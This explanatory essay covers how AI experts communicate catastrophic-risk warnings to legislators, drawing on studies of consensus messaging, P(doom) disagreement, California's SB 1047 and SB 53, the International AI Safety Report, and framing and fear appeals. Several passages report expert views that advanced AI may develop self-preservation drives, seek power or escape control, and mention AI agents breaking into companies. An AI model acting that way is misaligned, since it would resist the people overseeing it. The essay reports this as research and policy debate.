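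Nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction, so a legislator has to judge experts by smaller predictions. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons gave a timeframe of two to three years, which has now passed, and a senator could ask how accurate he was. She would need another expert to tell her, because specialists disagree about how much a model helps with such weapons. Even a good record of predicting AI two years ahead might not carry over to predictions twenty years ahead. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do not do significantly better than novices, or even than chance.

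### When a second expert counts

Goldman showed that when a second expert agrees with the first, the agreement may add nothing. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are.

He proved it with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief. Suppose that a legislator thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears an expert endorse it, and this expert is three times as likely to endorse a warning that is right as one that is wrong. Her odds should triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. When a second expert agrees, she should multiply the odds again, this time by

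P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the warning is right) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the warning is wrong)

The result depends on how the second expert reached his view. The middle row uses an invented figure for someone who checked part of the first expert's work.

| The second expert | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first | 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
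| Checked part of the first expert's work | 1.5 | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |
| Judged independently | 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

The second expert's agreement can be useless as evidence even if he doesn't always follow the first. If he is 80% likely to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, his agreement should leave the legislator's estimate at 25%.

Experts can be independent without working in isolation. A second expert might run his own experiment, or he might check the first expert's reasons and find no mistakes. Goldman counted both as independent, because in either case the second expert could have caught an error. Explanation therefore makes agreement more valuable. Other experts can only repeat or reject a warning given without reasons, but if a virologist publishes her method, a colleague who tests it and agrees adds evidence that she is right.

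This makes it hard to say how much evidence the hundreds of signatures on the 2023 extinction statement provided. Many of the signatories had worked for the same few companies or read the same arguments, so their signatures were weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements would have been. The sceptics also share employers and read one another's work. Goldman held that a minority can deserve more belief than a majority if its members are more reliable and more independent. A legislator who hears that many scientists agree with a warning could ask a few of them what they checked for themselves.

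### Telling people that scientists agree

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people learn that climate scientists agree. They recruited 10,527 people online. On average, participants thought that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. One group then read that the true figure is 97%, and another read a message that did not mention this figure.

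The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards, in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the percentage of the comparison group that an average reader of the 97% message would exceed, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

| Outcome | Difference | Share of comparison group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
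| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned the fact and became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real, but showed no sign of wanting governments to do more. Some earlier studies, mostly American, had found an effect on policy support. Većkalov and colleagues concluded that a single message is probably not enough to change people's preferences on major policies.

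The message did not backfire among people on the political right or among those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates more than others did, probably because they had started further from the truth. Some participants also read that 88% of climate experts consider the problem a crisis, but this did not further change their worry or their support for action. This may be because the 88% figure shows that some experts disagree, and earlier research had found that visible dissent can weaken such messages.

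The participants were volunteers, and about two-thirds had a university degree, so they don't represent their countries, and they were not officials. A legislator may also use a consensus differently from a voter, for instance to defend an unpopular vote. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that reporting agreement among AI scientists, which is nowhere near 97%, will be enough to get a law passed.

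### What AI experts disagree about

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which argues that the largest machine-learning conference should help build that consensus, acknowledges "immense disagreement" among experts even about current AI. The best-known measure of the disagreement is P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates from two computer scientists at the extremes, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

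Field surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level, about two-thirds of them academics, to find out why experts disagree so much about AI risk. He found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners can switch off, and thought others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

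The clusters overlapped more than the extreme estimates suggest. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. A person can think that campaigners exaggerate a danger and still want someone to work on it. A legislator who asks an expert only whether the danger is exaggerated will not learn whether the expert thinks researchers should be concerned about it.

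Many respondents had not studied the arguments they were judging. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and survival, and it is central to arguments such as Russell's. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to think that the risks are overstated, a weak correlation of −0.23. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it could equally be that worried people read more about the subject.

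He also gave each participant one of four short texts. One was by Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants' views barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This fits the result of the Harvard talk, where self-described experts were the hardest to persuade.

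Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to respond. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The survey was also published before AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, and those break-ins may have changed some minds about the off switch.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme popular with technologists. They had AI models break each guest's claims about the risks of AI into premises, then compare every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one. Where two arguments conflicted, they had the models look for the "root" disagreement, which would have to be settled before the others could be resolved.

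About 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned cause and effect, and 26% were forecasts. Present facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments but 19% of the roots, and only 11% of the roots concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can keep bad ones in check. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and thinks there will be no second chance after a failure.

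The debate about AI companions was different. There the guests often disagreed about what a genuine relationship is, and no experiment will tell them.

The host chose the podcast guests, so they are not a representative sample of experts. Most of the arguments left a premise unstated, and the AI models had to supply it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. The conclusion also matches what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it brought people worried about AI risk together with sceptics to debate.

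If this is right, committee members could usefully ask both witnesses how quickly they expect dangerous abilities to appear and whether a failure would be recoverable, instead of asking whether they are optimists. But values would matter again as soon as somebody proposed a law. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce its probability from 5% to 4%.

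### How California dealt with a divided field

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent AI catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of advanced models would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) adds that the bill required a yearly outside audit.

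Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom, criticized it. Governor Gavin Newsom could therefore cite a distinguished expert whether he signed the bill or vetoed it.

The Governor of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning a study of what the systems can do and how they are developing. He also objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that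 leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked evidence.

Newsom may have had other reasons. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and prominent California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed it. A politician who doesn't want to act can ask for more evidence, and the request sounds reasonable when experts disagree.

Newsom did commission the study in this case. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he announced it with the veto and named Li as one of the people he would work with. She led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June.

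In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check. They did not try to settle how likely a catastrophe was. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists transparency, the reporting of harmful incidents and flexible thresholds among the proposals. The group also recommended protecting whistleblowers. People who think disaster is likely would want all of these measures, and people who think it unlikely might want them too, as a way to find out if they are wrong.

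Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to include many of these ideas, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report dangers. It does not require an off switch or yearly outside audits.

The expert report was probably not the only reason the second bill succeeded. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it. But the report gave Newsom the study he had said was missing, and one of its leaders had opposed SB 1047. By Goldman's reasoning, her support for new transparency rules was better evidence than another endorsement from someone who had already supported SB 1047.

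### An international assessment

The 2023 summit in Britain led governments to try something similar on a larger scale, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. Nearly a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026.

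The report describes what researchers know about each risk and where they disagree. This is useful to officials mainly because they no longer have to work out which expert speaks for the field. On loss of control, the first edition recorded broad agreement that AI systems of the time could not cause it, but very different views on how likely it was in the next several years. Officials can learn from this that the virologist's kind of worry and Yampolskiy's kind are supported by different amounts of evidence.

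Experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* gives an example from the international report. Experts disagree about whether it is dangerous for a company to release a model that anyone can download and modify, but most now accept that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger that the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The virologist and the computer scientist in the invented hearing could settle much of their argument by comparing people who have the model with people who have only textbooks and a search engine.

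The report does not recommend policies or give an overall probability of catastrophe. Leaving these out made it easier for governments with different policies to support the report, but officials still have to decide what to do. The report can also cover only what its contributors can see, which excludes much of what companies know about unreleased models. It is also slow to reflect new developments. After the experts had finished writing the first edition, OpenAI announced results from a much stronger model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front. The team later began publishing shorter updates between editions.

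The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists also disagreed strongly at first and took years to reach a consensus. Their advantage was that the climate changes more slowly than AI does.

### Words for uncertainty

Even when experts agree on how likely something is, readers may misunderstand them. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as one of at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant by such terms. Their answers for both "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50% than the panel intended. The answers improved when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

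When an expert describes the probability of a rare catastrophe only in words, readers can overestimate the danger. If an expert believes the chance is 5% and writes "very unlikely", one reader may take this to mean 20%, while another may stop worrying. Writing "about 5%, or one chance in twenty" avoids both mistakes.

Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. They presented facts such as the number of unemployed people, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly when they gave a numerical range, but fell more when they said in words that the figure might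 be higher or lower.

These figures described the present and came from official sources. People may be less forgiving of a wide range in an estimate of the chance of a disaster. In the experiments with political chatbots, chatbots that expressed uncertainty were also slightly less persuasive. But a small loss of persuasion now may be worth accepting, because an expert who claims certainty and turns out to be wrong will have more trouble persuading people with her next warning.

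Officials may not take uncertainty into account even when experts state it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with officials, development workers and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated how well a programme worked, saw a study's results and revised their estimates. They made larger revisions when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to the study's precision, so an imprecise result influenced them nearly as much as a precise one should have.

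If officials treat AI the same way, they will believe good news about safety too readily and give a small test as much weight as a large one. The virologist could help by saying what the uncertainty means for the decision. Officials are less likely to overlook "We tested only twelve people, so another trial could easily reverse this" than a confidence interval.

### One number for a catastrophe

Many experts now sum up their view of AI in a single percentage. Journalists like these figures because they are short and easy to compare, but the figures often measure different things. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) repeats Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The table lists it with some other estimates.

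| Source | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 2036 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | The future goes "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not stated |

Amodei's 25% may include a permanent dictatorship, which Hubinger's figure leaves out, so Amodei is not necessarily the more worried of the two. Some estimates also assume governments will respond to the danger, while others assume they won't. A policymaker who hears a figure without being told which assumption it rests on can't tell whether it is the risk if she does nothing or the risk that remains even if she acts.

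A percentage does not show how confident a person is in it. Someone who has spent a year on the question and someone who has just made a guess can both say 10%. In the Harvard poll, Kestin and Soares found that people felt more confident after the talk even when their estimates had not changed. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Russell told AP that building superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. He surely meant that it was reckless, not that the risk was about 17%, the chance of dying with one bullet in six chambers.

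Experts' probability estimates are still useful for working out whether a disagreement matters to a policy decision. Suppose a testing rule would cost $1 billion and prevent one in ten disasters that would each cost $1 trillion. If the chance of such a disaster is p, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × $1 trillion, which exceeds the cost whenever p is above 1%. Experts who say 5% and 25% should both support the rule. Now suppose a long pause would cost $100 billion and prevent half of such disasters. It would be worth the cost only if p is above 20%, so the same two experts would disagree about the pause.

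The figures are invented. The method is much less helpful for extinction, because even a tiny probability of it seems to justify almost any expense, and many people distrust arguments of that form. For smaller disasters and cheap precautions, though, a committee may not need to know which expert's estimate is right.

### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts before it has much evidence of a risk, its measures may be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, a new AI ability may appear suddenly and leave no time to prepare. All sides say that policy should rest on evidence, but they disagree about how much is enough and who should have to produce it.

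Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with those of tobacco and oil companies, which spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies also control much of the evidence, so if governments refuse to act without it, a company can delay regulation by not looking for problems or not publishing what it finds. Casper and colleagues propose that the first laws aim to produce evidence, and they list fifteen measures for doing so, including a register of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

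One might reply that this reasoning could justify regulating almost any industry, since a lack of evidence would be grounds for a law. The comparison with tobacco is also more convincing in hindsight. By the 1950s researchers had large studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has similar evidence for extinction by AI. Disclosure rules also cost money, and a badly designed rule will produce reports that nobody reads.

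In July 2025 Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in the journal *Science*. Several of the twenty authors, including Li, had worked on the California report. The group puts more emphasis on scientific standards than Casper and his co-authors do, and wants governments to decide what counts as credible evidence so that hype doesn't drive policy. But it also wants laws that speed up research, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

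The two papers therefore recommend much the same first steps. The remaining disagreement is over whether a government may restrict companies directly, for example by banning the release of certain models, because of a danger that experts have predicted but not observed. The California group accepted prediction as a kind of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. But the physics of a bomb is well understood, whereas LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about what might cause AI to escape control.

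A committee could ask both sides in advance what result would change their minds. The virologist and the computer scientist might agree that a model is dangerous if a certain number of untrained people can complete a harmless version of the laboratory work with its help. The members could then write that test into the amendment, with a restriction that applies only to models that fail it. They could vote without first deciding who was right, and neither witness could easily demand a different standard once the results were in.

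## Framing: stories, near harms, extinction and fear

Framing is the choice of what to put first. The virologist could open her letter with a children's hospital ward in the member's district, a hostile government, or the cost of another pandemic, and still describe the same test and ask for the same amendment. Framing differs from explanation because she can change the opening without adding or removing reasons.

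Framing becomes distortion if it leaves the reader with a belief the expert would correct if asked, such as that a hostile government is already using the model. Even true sentences can do this. If a scientist mainly fears human extinction but writes only about lost jobs, an aide will reasonably conclude that she worries mainly about jobs.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested framing on American state legislators. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to invite more than 7,300 legislative offices by email to a webinar on AI policy.

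Each office received one of six emails at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for comparison, only background on the think tank. It also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff's examples of the stories are the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

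The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the comparison emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. The competition and ethics emails did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to engage.

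These percentages are relative. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the comparison email, a 34% increase would bring the number to 67. The links may explain part of the increase. The comparison email linked to the think tank's website, which an aide has less reason to open than a story about a wrongful arrest. No email combined a story with expert information, so the experiment can't show whether the two work better together.

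A click shows that someone in the office noticed the email, but that person may have been an intern and may have disagreed with it. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, when few state legislators heard much about AI. Neither frame was about catastrophe, so experts can't use the results to decide whether to mention extinction.

### Whether to lead with extinction

People who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether warnings should start with that risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that talk of extinction has not moved the public to act and probably won't. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster seems unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected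 to anything they have experienced.

They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. They would therefore start with harms that people already worry about. In their survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. They expect voters who come to care about AI for these reasons to press politicians for broader rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

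In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 American adults. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of the six themes. Messages about mental health, a subject the researchers recommend, also scored poorly, which they attribute mostly to one message about an AI therapist. Participants chose the other mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

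The method compares messages only with one another, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. Participants also judged the messages without having to act on them, and in the earlier poll of arguments about AI risk, the arguments people found compelling were often not the ones that changed their estimates. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

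Different worries also call for different laws. A legislator worried about jobs may fund retraining, and one worried about children may set a minimum age for using chatbots. Neither law would stop a company from building a system it can't control. An expert who wants outside laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities will eventually have to mention those abilities.

ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians in person, tells them plainly about the risk of extinction, and dozens of British parliamentarians have supported its campaign. One argument for this approach is that it protects trust. If a lawmaker discovers that an expert who spoke to her about jobs was privately afraid of extinction, she will wonder what else the expert left out. Another is that a lawmaker who finds the idea absurd can say so in a meeting and hear a reply, which a leaflet doesn't allow.

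The two groups are partly talking about different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize voters to pressure politicians, while ControlAI talks to the politicians directly. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of public pressure in about five million Twitter messages and in what members of Congress said about AI between 2017 and early 2021. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to follow, but among particular frames he found this pattern only for the economic one. This somewhat supports leading with jobs, although the order of events can't prove that the public influenced Congress, and people who discuss the economics of AI may be excited about growth rather than worried about jobs.

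More recent events support the case for plain speaking. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Jacob Coxon's announcement in September 2026. Nobody had softened that warning by talking about jobs. But it came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, so the wording alone doesn't explain the response.

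Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced both opinion and policy even though its subject was an existential threat. They explain that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings of an AI catastrophe should become easier to believe as people see AI cause smaller disasters.

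### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A comparison group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

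Reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, so the reading may have distracted them from those harms. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

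These results show that people can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but not that a legislature can deal with both. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on hiring software, and a survey taken just after people read headlines can't measure that competition for time. The experiments also give some support to Trippenbach and colleagues, since someone who warns about present harms is talking to people who already partly agree.

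### Making a distant danger feel close

One objection to leading with extinction is that people can't relate it to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to overcome this problem for two other remote risks, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Their program asked each participant about their life and used the answers to write the opening of a story. In the science version, for instance, the participant needed a specialist but had to wait 14 months for an appointment because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The participant continued the story, and the program suggested a few words at each pause.

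The researchers compared these people with others who read an expert's story on the same subject and with others who used the program to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with writing about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
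| Satellite attack: feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellite attack: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

A few minutes of writing made both risks feel closer to participants, but it clearly increased support for action only on satellites. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because satellite security divides people less along political lines. In the science experiment, only people who knew little about the subject changed their policy views noticeably. Most legislators know little about how AI could escape control, so for now stories about that risk might affect them as the satellite story affected the public. That could change if the parties take sides on the issue.

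Neither topic was extinction. Extinction is harder to turn into a personal story than a morning when the maps and card machines stop working, because nobody can describe their own life after humanity has died out. The virologist has an easier task, since she can describe an epidemic in the member's own town. An expert on loss of control could describe an earlier stage, such as AI agents shutting down a local hospital's computers. But vividness is not evidence, since the same program could make a very unlikely danger feel just as close.

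### Fear without a remedy

Health campaigners have long argued about whether to frighten people. A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they ignore some advice, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. According to a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened can try to control either the danger or their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes the model as predicting that people who believe they can take an effective step will consider taking it. Those who don't may instead try to stop feeling afraid by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling themselves that the danger is exaggerated.

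A legislator who hears that AI may kill everyone, but hears of nothing she could do about it, might decide that the expert is a crank because that would be more comfortable than believing the warning.

Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* mentions critics who think they work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who received a frightening message was closer to the intended outcome than about 61% of the comparison group.

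The effect was larger when the message asked people to do something once, like getting vaccinated, instead of repeatedly, like exercising. It was also larger when the message told people that the recommended action would work or that they were able to take it. Messages without this reassurance were less effective, but they did not backfire, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals did. The theory is therefore right that a remedy helps, but hearing of a threat without one does not usually leave people less persuaded than hearing no fear appeal at all.

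Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues rely on when they say that people turn away from reminders of death. The theory predicts that mentioning death makes some kinds of advice more effective and others less, depending on how the advice affects people's self-esteem. The 89 studies that mentioned death, out of 248, did not support these predictions. This weakens one explanation for why the extinction messages came last.

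Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated telling people that the recommended action works from telling them that they can do it. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said the action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people they could do it made no difference. Only one of the experiments varied the two independently, so most of this evidence comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests the virologist should explain how outside testing would have caught the dangerous model, and not just assure the member that she has the power to act.

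About 80% of the messages in that analysis concerned health, but AI may be more like the environment and other social problems, where the average effect was only 0.06. One possible reason is that a vaccine protects the person who gets it straight away, but one person flying less can't stop climate change. A voter can do similarly little about AI alone, and a legislator, though more powerful, still needs other people's votes. The analysis included only 11 comparisons on such topics, and none of the experiments was designed for legislators.

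Even in health, researchers measure people's intentions more often than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, frightening people about tetanus did not change how many got vaccinated.

### Extreme claims and credibility

An expert whose warning sounds extreme can lose credibility even if the warning is accurate. The top Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility.

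This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a legislator thinks 70% of witnesses on technology are careful and 30% are careless, and that 10% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones would predict a catastrophe. When a witness predicts one, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the witness is careful from 70% to about 37%. But if she learns that 30% of careful experts would say the same, her estimate should fall only to about 64%. This is why a prediction that sounds mad from the first person who makes it may do little damage to the tenth person's credibility, and why it helps when scientists as respected as Hinton and Bengio make it first.

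An expert can address the problem by being precise about what she believes, but claiming to be less worried than she is would be distortion. "AI could kill us all by 2030" may mean that the speaker thinks it will probably happen, or that the speaker puts the chance at 2% and considers that intolerable, and many listeners will assume the first. The expert can also begin with a claim the legislator can check, such as a published test result, and then explain how it relates to the larger danger.

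The senior Democrat did not believe Coxon but still supported a proposal for a special House committee on AI, partly because it would save staff from having to learn about the subject. A lawmaker can support a modest step for practical reasons without accepting the warning behind it.

### National security and the race with China

A warning can also present AI as a threat to the country, such as a tool for terrorists or a hostile state. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction had only modest appeal overall but did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants. An expert who wants to reach conservatives could reasonably start with such messages. Members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party were already discussing artificial general intelligence in 2025, long before most of their colleagues.

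But the same fear can support the opposite policy. If AI will give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, an American legislator may conclude that her country has to build it first, and that a safety rule that slows American companies would help China. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The United States built many more, and later learned that the Soviet Union had been behind.

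Racing China is a natural response if the threat is that China will have a powerful model and the United States won't. But winning doesn't help if nobody can control such a model, because an American one would be just as dangerous. An expert who talks only about national security leaves the legislator to guess which threat she means. The virologist can avoid this by saying that anybody who obtained the American company's model could use it to make a virus. If that is the threat, testing the model before release would protect Americans whatever China did.

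Fear of a common danger can also lead rivals to cooperate. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But both governments already understood what a nuclear war would do to them, and governments have no such shared understanding about loss of control over AI.

In the Schiff and Schiff experiment, emails about competition attracted as much interest as emails about ethics. That result doesn't show whether legislators favor slowing AI down or speeding it up, because someone who clicked on a story about rivalry with China may have wanted either.

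### How a frame divides the parties

A frame that persuades one party can alienate the other. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this happened in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 legislators and followed the debates over four AI measures that became law.

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasized that nobody could see how the software reached its results, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. But the bill gained votes partly because the sponsor had also dropped a requirement for developers to show that their software was free of bias.

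In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote. The following year, a bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Racial bias was only one of several concerns in the facial recognition debate, and six academics gave evidence in favour of the bill, though none had appeared at the insurance hearings.

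The Colorado comparison can't isolate the effect of the frame, because the witnesses and the opposing lobbies also differed. In the survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the people they would listen to on the ethics of AI, while Republicans gave private companies much more weight than Democrats did. A professor may therefore be a safer choice than a civil rights group or a technology executive to warn a divided committee.

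Extinction is not yet associated with one party in the way that racial justice is, which is an argument for talking about it. Some nearer harms are more likely to revive existing partisan disputes. But even when the parties are similarly concerned about a danger, they can disagree about the remedy. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 73% of legislators considered the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern, with little difference between the parties. Yet 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoured formal government regulation.

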